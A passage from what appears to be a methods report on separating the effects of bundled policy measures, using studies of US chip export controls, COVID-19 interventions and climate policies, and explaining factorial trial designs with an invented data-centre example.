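The 2007 rule also combined its licence requirement with three other measures. It tightened the review of licences for goods that BIS already controlled, and it required Chinese government statements about the end user for most licensed sales above $50,000. The effects of these two measures cancel out if both groups bought such goods to a similar extent. The third measure allowed trusted Chinese buyers, called "validated end-users", to receive restricted goods without a licence. Its effect doesn't cancel out, so the estimates measure the effect of the licence requirement with that exemption in place. Few Chinese firms could meet the exemption's conditions, so the requirement alone would probably have had only a slightly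 larger effect.

### Adding a second comparison

Trade data offer more than one comparison, because each shipment has a destination as well as a product code. Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino (2026), in *Throwing sand in the chips*, studied monthly exports of 32 products that the chip industry makes or uses. Their study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre covers January 2017 to August 2024 and four rounds of American controls, in June 2020, August 2022, October 2022 and November 2023. They estimated a triple difference:

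The estimate is the change in restricted products sent to China minus the change in restricted products sent elsewhere, minus the same difference for other products.

The first bracket removes a worldwide shortage of the restricted products. Subtracting the second removes a general slump in trade with China.

| Exporter | Chipmaking equipment sent to China | Chips sent to China |
|---|---|---|
| United States | No significant change | −22% to −36% |
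| Six other exporters together | +66% | No significant change |
| European Union | +139% | No significant change |
| Japan | +65% | −16%, weakly significant |
| Singapore | +94% | +37% |
| Taiwan | −38% | −26% |

The range for American chips comes from two statistical models, and the smaller figure is only weakly significant. A single product code can also combine the advanced chips that BIS restricted with ordinary ones that it did not. Nvidia designs its chips in the United States but has them made in Taiwan, so part of the effect on its sales may appear in Taiwan's row.

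A triple difference can't remove a change in Chinese demand that is specific to the restricted products. Chinese state funds were paying for new chip factories in these years, and a new factory needs the equipment that BIS restricted. Bonnet and colleagues could not control for demand in that much detail, because the control would coincide perfectly with the policy. When they controlled for shifts in demand across broader groups of products, the estimated increase in equipment exports from the other countries fell from 66 percent to about 37 percent. Much of the original estimate may therefore come from Chinese industrial policy, though some of that policy may itself have been a response to the export controls.

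The two columns of the table show effects on two kinds of trade, not the separate effects of the equipment controls and the chip controls. A chip control can raise sales of equipment, since a country that can't buy chips has more reason to build factories to make them. The 66 percent figure could include that response as well as Chinese buyers switching from American toolmakers to Dutch and Japanese ones. American rules on foreign goods made with American technology push the figure down. Bonnet and colleagues state that they can't separate these opposing mechanisms.

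They estimated the four rounds separately and found that equipment exports from the other countries rose by 28 percent after the October 2022 controls and by 74 percent after the November 2023 controls. But the Netherlands and Japan introduced their own equipment controls during 2023, and Chinese firms reportedly hurried to buy before the rules tightened further. The rise became pronounced only about eight months after an American control, which for the October 2022 round was mid-2023. Some of it may therefore be a reaction to Dutch and Japanese rules, already in force or expected.

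Bonnet and colleagues also left Entity List additions out of their list of policies, but the trade data still include the effects of those additions. A blacklisted chipmaker buys the machines that the product controls cover, so its lost purchases add to the apparent effect of the product controls in every comparison.

This kind of analysis starts from the legal text, which establishes what each measure covered. *Sino-US S&T Frictions and Transnational Knowledge Flows* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) starts from outcomes instead. It uses machine learning to sort thousands of technology fields by how cross-border patenting changed between 2015 and 2020, and finds significant declines in only a limited number of them. The paper describes this result as the compound effect of overlapping policies. Knowing where patenting declined does little to help an evaluator separate the effects of those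 policies without also knowing which policies applied to each field.

### Companies on the Entity List

The Entity List names individual companies, so an evaluator can compare listed companies with unlisted competitors in the same industry. Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa (2026), in *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms*, made this comparison using financial data from 2012 to 2024. BIS added companies in different years, so they compared each year's newly listed companies with companies that BIS had not listed by then, measuring changes from the year before the listing. They gave more weight to unlisted companies that had resembled the listed ones before the listing.

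Listing reduced revenue by 58 percent, total assets by 36 percent and employment by 33 percent. It had no statistically significant effect on profit or on the solvency ratio, which measures a company's ability to meet its debts. Albertson and colleagues conclude that listing shrinks companies but does not, on average, force them out of business.

The second half of that conclusion is weak because of how they selected the sample. Of 1,227 Chinese companies on the list, they found 660 in their database, and only 149 had enough data. A listed company needed at least three years of data after its listing, which excluded any that failed sooner. The size effects have a different weakness. A company may respond to a listing by moving business to a new affiliate that isn't on the list. The listed company's revenue then falls even if the business continues, and the data don't show how often this happened.

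Comparing listed with unlisted companies removes the effects of some of the other measures. The chip controls of October 2022 applied to listed and unlisted electronics companies alike, so their effect cancels to the extent that both groups wanted the same chips. The effects of other American lists are harder to remove because those lists can name the same companies. One bans American portfolio investment in certain Chinese companies, and another restricts their business with American defence contractors. When a company is on several lists, its losses reflect all of them. Dropping companies on several lists from the sample would show how much the overlap matters, but the estimates would become less precise because there are only 149 companies to begin with.

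The 58 percent is also an average over very different packages of measures. A company that BIS listed in 2018 faced no general ban on advanced AI chips, while one listed in 2023 did. Listing probably adds less when a company already can't buy the best chips. The reported loss of revenue rises from 35 percent in the first year after listing to 82 percent in the fifth, but this may be partly because the two figures cover different companies, since only those listed before 2020 have five years of data.

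State support raises the same question here as Chinese chip subsidies do. If Beijing gives companies more money because Washington listed them, the 58 percent is the loss that remains after that support. That is the right figure for an American official who expects Beijing to react the same way next time, but it doesn't measure how much damage losing American goods would do by itself. Support that would have grown anyway makes listing look less harmful than it was. Albertson and colleagues suggest that support may explain why assets did not fall significantly at listed electronics and computer companies, but their data don't include subsidies.

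They cite four earlier studies, by Shen, Anwar, He, Hu and their co-authors, which found that listing led to better innovation performance, higher R&D intensity or more patents. These findings are compatible with large losses of revenue. R&D intensity is R&D spending divided by revenue, so it can rise while R&D spending falls. If a company's revenue falls from 100 to 42 and its R&D spending from 10 to 6, its R&D intensity rises from 10 to 14 percent even though it spends 40 percent less on R&D. Patent counts aren't divided by revenue, so they are better evidence of a real response. Albertson and colleagues also found a partial recovery in intangible assets, which include patents, in the fourth and fifth years after listing.

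### Comparing the weeks around an announcement

Measures can also cover some periods and not others. In *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026) examined activity on GitHub, a website where programmers share code, around four American policy dates. They counted "forks", the copies developers make of a project to use or change it. After the policy dates, weekly forks per project on large language models rose by 0.143 in the series they associate with China and by 0.012 in the American one. The gap of 0.131 is about one extra fork of each project every eight weeks. They also compared the two countries' forks of other software to account for changes in overall programming activity.

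Jin and colleagues say the gap is consistent with Chinese developers turning to open models, which anyone can download and run, as access to chips became less certain. Several features of the study's design make this interpretation hard to accept.

They inferred each developer's country from the time of day, counting any fork up to hour 17 as Chinese and any later one as American. They don't name the time zone, but GitHub's public records use Coordinated Universal Time. If they used it too, the "Chinese" hours run from 8 a.m. to 2 a.m. in Beijing and include the whole European working day and the morning in New York. In any time zone, the Chinese series gets 18 of the 24 hours. If interest in language models grew everywhere and developers forked projects evenly through the day, the Chinese series would rise three times as much as the American one. That wouldn't explain a ratio of twelve to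 one, but some of the gap may have nothing to do with China.

The choice of dates causes further trouble.

| Date | Policy | Complication |
|---|---|---|
| 9 August 2022 | CHIPS and Science Act | It mainly subsidised American factories, and Washington restricted two Nvidia chips later that month |
| 7 October 2022 | Controls on chips and equipment | The week before was almost entirely a national holiday in China |
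| 17 October 2023 | Revised chip controls | BIS announced them a month before they took effect |
| 2 December 2024 | Equipment and memory controls | BIS added 140 names to the Entity List at the same time |

Jin and colleagues looked at the five weeks before and after each date. The window after the CHIPS Act runs to mid-September 2022, and the window before the October controls opens at the start of that month. Forks made in early September therefore count both as after the CHIPS Act and as before the October controls. A rise in forks at that time, whatever its cause, would make the response to the CHIPS Act look larger and could hide a response to the October controls.

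Jin and colleagues measured every change from the week before the policy, which for the October 2022 controls coincided with China's National Day holiday. Chinese developers would have forked more projects the following week even without the controls. The comparison with other software removes this rebound only if it was equally large for both kinds of project. Thanksgiving creates a similar problem for the American series in 2024, which would make the gap too small.

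The pooled estimate of how restrictions affect Chinese developers, 0.143, includes the weeks after the CHIPS Act, a subsidy law that has no obvious place in it. Jin and colleagues report that the gap was largest around the export controls that directly limited computing power. An estimate for those dates alone would be more useful.

New models also attract forks. DeepSeek released its V3 model on 26 December 2024, less than four weeks after the December controls. A popular Chinese model would draw more attention from Chinese developers to language-model projects in particular, so comparisons with the American series and the other software would not remove its effect. With only four dates, one badly timed release can change the average a lot, and adding projects doesn't help if the same event affects all of them in the same week. Repeating the calculation for a few hundred dates with no new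 policy would show how often a gap of 0.131 appears by chance.

Like a synthetic China, even a perfect version of this design would show only the combined effect of each batch of measures.

### When the comparison group reacts too

A measure can also affect the comparison group, which can make the measure's effect look larger or smaller than it is. Suppose a listed company loses 40 units of revenue because of its listing. If a competitor in the comparison group picks up 10 of them, the comparison gives −40 − 10 = −50. If the competitor instead loses 10 because American suppliers become nervous about selling to any Chinese firm, the comparison gives −40 − (−10) = −30.

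Both reactions are plausible for the Entity List, and there is direct evidence for the second. In *Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling*, Crosignani, Han and colleagues (2024) found that once export controls reached some of a US supplier's Chinese customers, the supplier became more likely to drop others that the controls did not target. The 58 percent figure is too small if many of these customers are in the comparison group, and too large if the listed companies' lost sales went mainly to unlisted competitors. Albertson and colleagues don't measure these market-wide effects, so the direction of the error is unknown.

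Bonnet and colleagues could estimate the size of one spillover in the chipmaking equipment trade. Exports to Southeast Asian countries, which were part of their comparison group, also rose after the American controls, possibly because shipments continued to China or because new factories were built in Southeast Asia. When the researchers estimated the change for those countries separately, the estimated increase in equipment exports to China rose from 66 to 73 percent, so the spillover had made the main result slightly too small.

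The 2007 rule may have moved researchers from comparison firms to restricted firms. Liu and colleagues estimate that the number of active inventors at restricted firms rose by about 30 percent relative to comparison firms. Any inventor who made that move would count twice in the estimate, once as a gain for restricted firms and once as a loss for comparison firms. Patents could then rise at restricted firms without a matching increase in China as a whole.

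Subtracting one group's change from the other's removes any effect the measure has on both. If fear of the 2007 rule had led every Chinese importer to do more research, the restricted and dropped groups would have risen by the same amount and the estimate would have been zero. An evaluator therefore can't multiply the effect per firm by the number of firms to get a national total, and claims about China's total computing power need other evidence.

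Evaluators can look for spillovers by dividing the comparison group by exposure. Unlisted companies that share an American supplier with a listed company are more likely to be affected if suppliers become overly cautious, and direct competitors of a listed company are more likely to gain its customers. If leaving out the exposed companies changes the estimate little, spillovers of these kinds are probably small.

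The rule of November 2026 applies its licence requirement for advanced chips to all data centres in Malaysia, but applies its remote-access control only to those that supply "significant" computing power to Chinese companies. Comparing the two kinds of data centre could isolate the added effect of the remote-access control. However, Chinese customers might respond by moving their rentals to many data centres that each stay below the threshold. The comparison would have to account for this shift, or the control would appear to have removed computing power that Chinese companies are still using.

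## Estimating many measures in one statistical model

Comparing groups within a country usually isolates one measure at a time, while a joint model estimates the effects of all the measures at once. An evaluator pools data from many places and records when each measure was in force in each place. If one country closes schools a week before it bans large events and another does the reverse, the week between the two dates gives some information about each measure's effect. The most ambitious joint models have studied COVID-19 restrictions and climate policy.

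### The model and its assumptions

Pandemic models explain the reproduction number R, the average number of people whom one infected person infects. An epidemic grows when R is above 1 and shrinks when it is below 1. In the usual multiplicative model, R in country c on day t is

R_ct = R_0c × exp(−α_1 x_1ct) × exp(−α_2 x_2ct) × …,

where R_0c is the country's reproduction number with no measures, x_ict is 1 if measure i is in force and 0 if it is not, and α_i is the strength of measure i. If α_i is 0.48, the measure multiplies R by exp(−0.48) = 0.62, a cut of 38 percent. In the additive version, each measure removes a fixed share of the original transmission. Closing businesses might remove the 35 percent of infections that happen there, whatever else is closed.

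Seven measures allow 128 combinations, and the multiplicative model describes all of them with seven effects and a starting level for each country. *How Robust are the Estimated Effects of Nonpharmaceutical Interventions against COVID-19?* (Sharma, Mindermann and colleagues, 2020) states the assumptions behind this simplification and acknowledges that they don't hold in reality.

- A measure has the same effect whatever other measures are in force.
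- It has the same effect in every country and every month. In fact, some governments made residents fill in a form before leaving home during a stay-at-home order, and others did not.
- It takes full effect on its recorded date, so the dates have to be right.
- Nothing missing from the list changed transmission. If people began staying at home by choice in the week when schools closed, the model credits both changes to the school closures.

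The last assumption is especially doubtful. *Effects of non-pharmaceutical interventions on COVID-19 transmission*, a review of evidence from four countries, notes that governments acted in response to case numbers, and the same numbers probably frightened the public into acting too.

Whether measures interact also depends on the scale. If two measures each halve R, together they take it from 4 to 2 and then to 1. The multiplicative model describes this without an interaction. But by the definition used for the chip rule and the remote-access rule, the interaction is +1, because each measure alone changes R by −2, for a sum of −4, while the package changes it by −3.

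Sharma and colleagues also worked out what the model estimates when its assumptions fail. In one version, the estimated factor for a measure is the average R on the days when it was in force, divided by the average R that the model predicts for those days without it. This factor reflects the measure's average added effect, given whichever other measures were in force. In the chip example, if the data came from countries with no rules, only the chip rule, or both rules, the model would estimate a 43 percent cut from the remote-access rule, which achieves a cut of only 5 percent alone.

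### Eleven countries in one month

*Estimating the effects of non-pharmaceutical interventions on COVID-19 in Europe* (Flaxman, Mishra and colleagues, 2020) studied 11 countries whose governments introduced five kinds of measure between 2 and 29 March 2020. The governments encouraged social distancing, told people with symptoms to isolate, closed schools, banned public events and, in ten of the countries, imposed a lockdown. Most countries tested few people at the time, so the researchers estimated infections from deaths up to 4 May.

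They found that R fell by 82 percent, from about 3.8 to an average of 0.66. They attributed an 81 percent reduction to lockdown, with a 95 percent credible interval (the Bayesian counterpart of a confidence interval) of 75 to 87 percent. That left almost none of the reduction to the other four measures. They said the separate effects of those four were not identifiable because the measures were introduced so close together.

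R also fell in Sweden, which had no lockdown. The model assumed that a measure has the same effect everywhere, but it could fit Sweden's fall because it let the last measure in each country have an additional effect specific to that country. That last measure was a lockdown in most countries and a ban on public events in Sweden. Soltesz, Gustafsson and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *The effect of interventions on COVID-19* that the ban therefore appeared to cut R by 71 percent in Sweden and by less than 2 percent in the other ten countries.

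They suspected that the model attributed most of the effect to whichever measure came last. To test this, they reran the original code with slightly different Swedish dates, all of which the Flaxman team had used in one version or another.

| Swedish ban on events | Swedish school closure | Measure that came last and got most of the credit |
|---|---|---|
| 29 March, when the limit fell to 50 people | 18 March | Ban on public events |
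| 12 March, when the limit was 500 people | 18 March | School closure |
| 12 March | Not counted, since younger pupils stayed in school | Encouragement of social distancing |

Deaths follow infections by about three weeks on average, and the delay varies a lot from person to person. Death counts therefore mix infections from before and after a measure, which makes it hard to tell from them which of two measures introduced a few days apart made R fall. How much of the fall the model attributes to each measure then depends heavily on the model's structure. Soltesz and colleagues concluded that the Flaxman team had treated an assumption of its model as a finding.

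In their reply to Soltesz and colleagues, Flaxman and five co-authors conceded that the measures' effects can't be separated using deaths from one country alone. Britain, for example, introduced its lockdown and its ban on events together, so a higher estimate for one means a lower estimate for the other. But they argued that lockdown's effect stood out when they combined data from all the countries, whichever method they used to combine it.

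| How the model combines countries | Probability that lockdown was the most effective measure |
|---|---|
| Every measure has the same effect in all countries | 76% |
| Each country has its own model, and the results are averaged | 96% |
| Measures have a shared effect that can vary by country | 100% |

All three rows use the same deaths and the same dates, so the difference between 76 and 100 percent comes from assumptions about how similar the countries are. Sweden has a large influence on this comparison. When the Flaxman team left Sweden out, the model in the first row gave much the same estimates as the published model.

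The team also simulated epidemics with the real dates. They gave one measure an average effect of 59 percent and the others 5 percent each, and added an unrecorded influence that began at a random time. The model identified the strong measure whether it was lockdown, school closure or self-isolation, which is good evidence that it doesn't always attribute the effect to the last measure. But the test was easier than the real problem, because people changed their behaviour in the same weeks as governments acted, not at random times, and because several moderately strong measures would be harder to tell apart than one strong one.

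Voluntary changes seem to bias such models. *Comparing modelling approaches for the estimation of government intervention effects in COVID-19* applied three methods to American data and found that methods without an explicit comparison group tended to overestimate the measures' effects.

### Forty-one countries with more varied dates

*Inferring the effectiveness of government interventions against COVID-19* (Brauner, Mindermann and colleagues, 2020) used data on cases and deaths from 41 countries between January and May 2020. Its model let every measure's effect vary between countries. The model also included random daily disturbances to transmission, so that it didn't have to attribute every change in R to a listed measure. The prior gave each measure an 80 percent chance of reducing R.

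| Measure | Reduction in R | 95% prediction interval | Result in 206 checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gatherings of at most 1,000 people | 23% | 0 to 40% | Moderate in 81% |
| Gatherings of at most 100 | 34% | 12 to 52% | Moderate in 66% |
| Gatherings of at most 10 | 42% | 17 to 60% | Large in 99% |
| Some high-risk businesses closed | 18% | −8 to 40% | Moderate in 58% |
| Most nonessential businesses closed | 27% | −3 to 49% | Moderate in 98% |
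| Schools and universities closed | 38% | 16 to 54% | Large in 96% |
| Stay-at-home order, added to the rest | 13% | −5 to 31% | Small in 96% |

"Moderate" means a reduction of 17.5 to 35 percent. The prediction intervals are wide because they reflect differences between countries as well as uncertainty about the average. The estimates for gatherings and for businesses are cumulative, so the 42 percent includes the effect of the looser limits.

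Brauner and colleagues could separate the effects of most measures because governments had not coordinated. For an average pair of measures, the data contained 504 country-days with one in force and not the other, and the lowest count for any pair was 148. Consecutive days in one country are not independent observations, so these counts overstate the amount of information. Schools and universities closed at almost the same time nearly everywhere, with exceptions in Iceland and Sweden, so the dataset gave no reliable estimate for either closure alone.

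The 13 percent for stay-at-home orders and Flaxman's 81 percent for lockdown measure different things. Governments that issued stay-at-home orders almost always had all the other measures in place, so the 13 percent is the effect of adding an order to those measures. According to Brauner and colleagues, Flaxman's "lockdown" included the effects of several measures that they counted separately. The two teams' estimates for all the measures together are close, at 77 percent (67 to 85) for Brauner and 82 percent for Flaxman, but they divide that effect among the measures very differently. Neither the 13 percent nor the 81 percent shows what a stay-at-home order would do in a country with no other restrictions.

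The model also predicts the effect of combined measures. If R starts at 3.3, closing schools, universities and high-risk businesses and limiting gatherings to 10 people reduces it to 3.3 × 0.62 × 0.82 × 0.58 = 0.97. That is just low enough to shrink an epidemic without a stay-at-home order, but a modest interaction between the measures could push R back above 1.

The percentages in the last column of the table are not probabilities of being right, because few of the 206 checks tested the structure of the model. Of these checks, 125 varied the assumed delays between infection, further infection and reporting, 42 left out countries, and only three changed the model's structure. Sharma and colleagues tested structure more thoroughly by fitting eight different models to an earlier version of the data. The two models without daily disturbances, including a version of Flaxman's, were more sensitive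 to unobserved factors and predicted new countries less well. The other six gave broadly similar rankings. In *Estimating the effects of non-pharmaceutical interventions on the number of new infections*, another team fitted its own model to Brauner's data and found smaller effects, but ranked the measures in a very similar order. The ranking of the measures therefore deserves more trust than the estimated sizes of their effects.

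### Finding the effect before the cause

Climate policy has too many measures for a model of this kind. *Climate policies that achieved major emission reductions* (Stechemesser, Koch and colleagues, 2024) used a database of about 1,500 policies that 41 countries adopted or tightened between 1998 and 2022. Controlling for all of them would have meant treating every country as treated and left little statistical power. So the researchers reversed the usual order, first searching for sudden falls in emissions and then looking for policies that could explain them.

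The search uses a regression for each of four sectors (buildings, electricity, industry and transport), with developed and developing economies handled separately:

log E_ct = ordinary influences + Σ τ_js × D_js + error,

where E_ct is emissions in country c and year t. The ordinary influences include national output, population, weather and the country's own trend. D_js is 1 for country j from year s onwards and 0 otherwise, so τ_js is a lasting break in that country's emissions relative to the others. Every country and year supplies a possible break, and a selection algorithm keeps only those with strong statistical support.

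The threshold has to be strict because each sector has 820 candidate breaks, one for each of 20 possible years in 41 countries. A 1 percent false-positive rate would produce about eight breaks by chance, and a 0.1 percent rate about one. *Effective climate policies for major emission reductions of ozone precursors* (2025) applied break detection to other pollutants at both rates and reached consistent results.

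Stechemesser and colleagues found 69 breaks, in which emissions fell by an average of 19.4 percent. A generalised form of synthetic control gave falls of similar size. For 63 of the breaks, the database contained at least one new or tightened policy within two years of the break.

Chance could explain much of that 91 percent match rate. If each of the 1,500 policies belongs to one country and one sector, each sector in a country had about 0.37 policies a year on average. A window of two years on either side of a break covers five calendar years, so it would contain an average of 1.8 policies. If policies fell at random, about 84 percent of such windows would contain at least one, even around dates when nothing happened to emissions. Policies actually cluster, which lowers that figure, but a nearby policy is still weak evidence of a cause.

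### Policy mixes and single policies

About 70 percent of the breaks coincided with two or more policies. For most instruments, emissions fell more on average when the instrument was part of a mix. In the buildings sector, emissions fell by 32 percent when bans and phase-outs were part of a mix and by 13 percent when they were used alone. Taxation was the exception, with effects about as large or larger when it was the only instrument.

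Bans cut emissions by 13 percent alone and by 32 percent in combination with other policies, assuming the countries are comparable. The 19-point difference includes both the effect the other policies would have had alone and any interaction between them and the ban. If the other policies would have cut emissions by 19 percent alone, the interaction is zero. The averages for bans don't include a figure for the other policies alone, so they don't establish that the policies reinforce each other.

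The study also compares only successes. It could detect a break only if emissions fell by at least 4.5 to 13 percent, depending on the case. The average for single policies therefore excludes a ban that cut emissions by 3 percent, and the average for mixes excludes a mix that achieved nothing. The averages show how large the successes were but not how often each approach succeeds, which a government choosing between a mix and a single policy also needs to know. Some of the groups are also tiny. Subsidies alone account for 67 percent of the successes in the electricity sectors of developing economies, which appears to mean two breaks out of three.

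A break in emissions that coincides with a mix of policies also doesn't show that the whole mix caused it. British electricity emissions had downward breaks in 2015 and 2016, after a minimum carbon price began in 2013. Earlier research gave most of the credit to that price, but Stechemesser and colleagues list at least six other measures from the same period, including stricter pollution standards and the announcement of a coal phase-out. They acknowledge that a single policy may account for most of a mix's effect or may weaken it, and call their evidence on mixes suggestive.

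Some summaries omitted this caution. The OECD's *What works groundbreaking evaluation on the effectiveness of climate policies* (2025) states without qualification that mixes are more effective than stand-alone policies. The University of Oxford's alumni article *96% of climate policy since 1998 failed* apparently bases its headline on 63 successes among 1,500 policies. That calculation treats every policy without a large, detectable break as a failure. It also counts each success as one policy, although most of the breaks matched several policies.

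In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to analysis of 1,500 climate policies*, Michael Grubb of University College London called the study by Stechemesser and colleagues the most sophisticated to date, but argued that it misses thousands of smaller efforts and their cumulative effect. The researchers accept that they can't measure policies with minor effects. Break detection is suited to finding dramatic successes, but it may miss a slow decline in emissions that ten modest policies produce together.

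Later work supports the breaks more firmly than the polic explanations given for them. *Bayesian Indicator-Saturated Regression* (2026) re-examined a 2022 study that had used the same approach on transport emissions in 15 European countries. It confirmed the largest breaks and found additional ones, but differed systematically from the earlier study in which policies it credited. Arvanitopoulos and colleagues (2026) studied whole national portfolios, covering 3,917 policy instruments in 43 countries. They found that emissions per unit of output fell faster where portfolios specialised in particular instruments and sectors. This is hard to reconcile with a general rule that more varied mixes work better, although the two studies measure different outcomes.

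### What a joint model of AI rules would need

The pandemic models came closest to separating the effects of individual measures because they covered many countries that introduced measures on different dates, and the outcome responded within weeks. Having varied dates in many places matters most. The meta-analysis *Effectiveness of non-pharmaceutical public health interventions against COVID-19* drew almost entirely on studies that tracked outcomes before and after a measure, and it could not determine which measure had worked best.

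| | Pandemic measures | Climate policies | AI rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places | 41 countries | 41 countries, four sectors in each | One main target for chip controls, and few developers of the largest models |
| Timing | Days or weeks apart, in different orders | Spread over 25 years, often in clusters | Batches, mostly in one order |
| Outcome | Daily cases and deaths | Yearly emissions | Monthly trade, but no regular count of computing power or model safety |
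| Delay | About three weeks from infection to death | Up to two years, by assumption | Possibly years for equipment controls |
| What researchers could separate | Most of seven measures, but not schools from universities | Large breaks, usually with several candidate policies | Nothing yet by this method |

A joint model also needs an accurate list of measures. Brauner and colleagues found that the public databases of pandemic measures were incomplete and contained wrong dates, so they built their own. Two researchers investigated each country separately, which took each of them about an hour and a half, and then compared their entries. The OECD database behind the climate study sorts policies into 48 types, records when governments adopt or tighten them, and uses official data that the countries have verified.

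AI policy databases are set up to help people find rules. The OECD keeps one of national AI initiatives, and Georgetown University keeps an archive of AI laws and standards called AGORA. Each entry covers a whole initiative or document, but an evaluator needs an entry for each component, with the dates it was in force, the organisations it covered, its strictness and every later change. A list of documents would treat the chip and equipment controls of October 2022 as one measure and give the AI Diffusion Rule a start date, although BIS never enforced it. The Swedish reruns show how much credit can shift between measures when one date moves by 17 days.

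Existing AI policy databases therefore can't support such a model by themselves. Correcting the list would probably be easier than measuring the outcome, since the first round of research on 41 countries took Brauner's team only about 120 hours. No one publishes a count of the computing power available to Chinese developers that is nearly as frequent as the daily count of deaths, and there is no agreed measure of how safe a country's AI models are. Even with both, there would still be too few cases.

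Trade in chips and chipmaking equipment comes closest to meeting the conditions. Customs offices record it every month for many products and destinations. A joint model could code each American, Dutch and Japanese control by the products and countries it covered and the date it took effect, instead of treating the American rounds as the only policies. The model would still need to account for Chinese state demand, which Bonnet and colleagues could not fully do. It would also estimate effects only on recorded trade, which leaves out smuggled chips and rented computing power. Governments could create the missing combinations for future rules by varying one component at a time.

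## Varying one part on purpose

A regulator can create the missing combinations by randomly choosing which firms or sites face which components. This kind of experiment is called a factorial trial. Statisticians developed the method for agricultural experiments, according to *Causal inference from 2^k factorial designs using the potential outcomes model* (2012), and medical researchers now use it to learn which parts of a treatment matter.

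### Three components, eight combinations

Suppose a regulator wants data centres to keep better track of restricted chips. It is considering random inspections (A), monthly stock reports (B) and a named employee responsible for the chips (C). Each component can be present (+1) or absent (−1), which gives 2^3 = 8 combinations. The regulator randomly assigns 240 data centres, 30 to each combination, and counts each centre's missing chips at the end of the year. The results here are invented.

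| Run | A | B | C | A × B | Missing chips per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | +1 | 40 |
| 2 | +1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 36 |
| 3 | −1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | 38 |
| 4 | +1 | +1 | −1 | +1 | 22 |
| 5 | −1 | −1 | +1 | +1 | 40 |
| 6 | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | 36 |
| 7 | −1 | +1 | +1 | −1 | 38 |
| 8 | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | 22 |

To estimate the effect of inspections (A), the evaluator subtracts the average of the four runs without A (39) from the average of the four with it (29), which gives −10. B and C don't distort this comparison, because each is present in half of the runs on both sides. Sorting the same 240 data centres by B gives −8, and by C gives 0. Every data centre contributes to all three estimates, whereas three separate trials of the same precision would need 720 data centres. *Using the multiphase optimization strategy (MOST) to optimize an HIV care continuum* describes a planned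 trial of five components of HIV care that needed 512 participants for this reason, compared with 2,560 for five separate experiments.

The −10 is an average over four situations. Inspections reduce missing chips by only 4 per 1,000 when they are the only measure (run 2 minus run 1), which is their standalone effect. They reduce missing chips by 16 per 1,000 when the other two components are in force (run 8 minus run 7), which is their added effect. The trial can estimate both, but each estimate uses only 60 of the 240 data centres, so its standard error is twice that of the −10. A government that only wants to know what repealing each component would do should instead use four groups of 60, one with the full package and three that each lack one component. That design estimates the added effects with a standard error about 1.4 times that of the −10.

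The A × B column measures how the first two components interact. The runs marked +1 average 31 and those marked −1 average 37, a difference of −6. This is half the interaction under the definition used for the chip rule and the remote-access rule, which gives −18 − (−4 − 2) = −12.

### Running only half of the combinations

Eight versions of a rule may be more than a regulator can administer. A common way to halve the number is to set C equal to the product of A and B, which leaves four.

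| Run | A | B | C = A × B | Missing chips per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | +1 | −1 | −1 | 36 |
| 3 | −1 | +1 | −1 | 38 |
| 5 | −1 | −1 | +1 | 40 |
| 8 | +1 | +1 | +1 | 22 |

The estimate for C is now (40 + 22)/2 − (36 + 38)/2 = −6. Naming a responsible employee has no effect in this example, so the whole −6 comes from the interaction between inspections and reports. The column for C is identical to the column for A × B, so no analysis of these four runs can separate the two effects, which statisticians call "aliased". Running the other four combinations later would give +6 for C, and the two estimates would average to the correct answer, 0, if nothing else had changed in the meantime.

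The problem is less serious with more components. *Multiphase optimization of a multicomponent intervention for informal dementia caregivers* describes a trial that uses 16 of 32 combinations and can still estimate the effects of all five components and their two-way interactions. Every group in the trial receives some treatment, which would suit a regulator that doesn't want to leave any firm unregulated. *Factorial Designs Help to Understand How Psychological Therapy Works* describes a trial of online therapy that uses 32 of the 128 combinations of seven components. The estimate for one component also includes two four-way interactions and a five-way one, which the researchers assume are negligible. Ignoring a two-way interaction, as the four-run design requires, is much riskier when a government has chosen the components to reinforce each other.

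In the extreme case, governments always adopt the package whole. Only run 1, with no measures, and run 8, with all three, are left, so the columns for A, B and C are identical. The evaluator gets the same figure, −18, for each measure.

### An anti-poverty programme and its parts

Randomising who receives a package doesn't by itself separate the effects of its components. In *A multifaceted program causes lasting progress for the very poor*, Banerjee, Duflo and colleagues (2015) tested a "graduation" programme in Ethiopia, Ghana, Honduras, India, Pakistan and Peru. BRAC, a Bangladeshi charity, had designed the programme to lift the poorest villagers into self-employment. It combined six activities: giving an asset such as livestock; providing food or cash for several months; training; frequent home visits; help with saving; and health or life-skills education. The trials covered 10,495 households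 and offered the programme to about half of them.

All ten main outcomes had improved by the end of the programme, and eight were still significantly better a year later. BRAC theorised that the combination was both necessary and sufficient for lasting gains. Banerjee and colleagues note that the trials tested only whether it was sufficient. The estimates also measure slightly different things in different countries. In Ethiopia, the comparison households were already receiving food through a government work scheme, so the estimate there is the added effect of the other activities.

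The researchers included extra groups at the Ghana site to examine two of the components. *Unpacking a Multi-Faceted Program to Build Sustainable Income for the Very Poor*, by Banerjee, Karlan and colleagues, reports on 4,177 households in 276 villages. Of these households, 333 received the full programme and another 333 received everything except a weekly visit to collect savings. A further 733 received only the savings visits, about half of them with a 50 percent top-up on deposits, and 164 received only four goats.

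The savings groups fill all four cells of a two-by-two table. The effects below were measured after three years and are given in standard deviations, relative to villages with no programme. The savings-only row excludes households that received the top-up.

| | Income | Financial inclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Savings visits only | −0.01 | 0.16 |
| Rest of the programme only | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| Both | 0.20 | 0.42 |
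| Interaction | 0.03 | 0.13 |

The savings visits added almost nothing to income, with or without the rest of the programme. But when the programme ended, households that had received both the visits and the rest of the programme had $12.90 more in savings than the sum of the two separate effects would predict, a statistically significant difference. A government could therefore drop the visits if it cared only about income, but not if it wanted households to build up savings.

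The evidence on goats is weaker. Households that received only goats had no higher incomes after three years than the comparison group, while households that received the programme without savings visits did better than the goats-only group by 0.24 standard deviations. But the researchers added the goats-only group late and had no baseline survey for it. Its households were smaller, and adjusting for such differences reduced the gap to 0.14, which is no longer statistically significant.

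Even with a clear gap, the study could not have identified which component caused it. The two groups differed in training, home visits, cash support and health services, and no group received everything except the asset. The study therefore can't estimate the added effect of the asset or separate the effect of coaching from that of cash.

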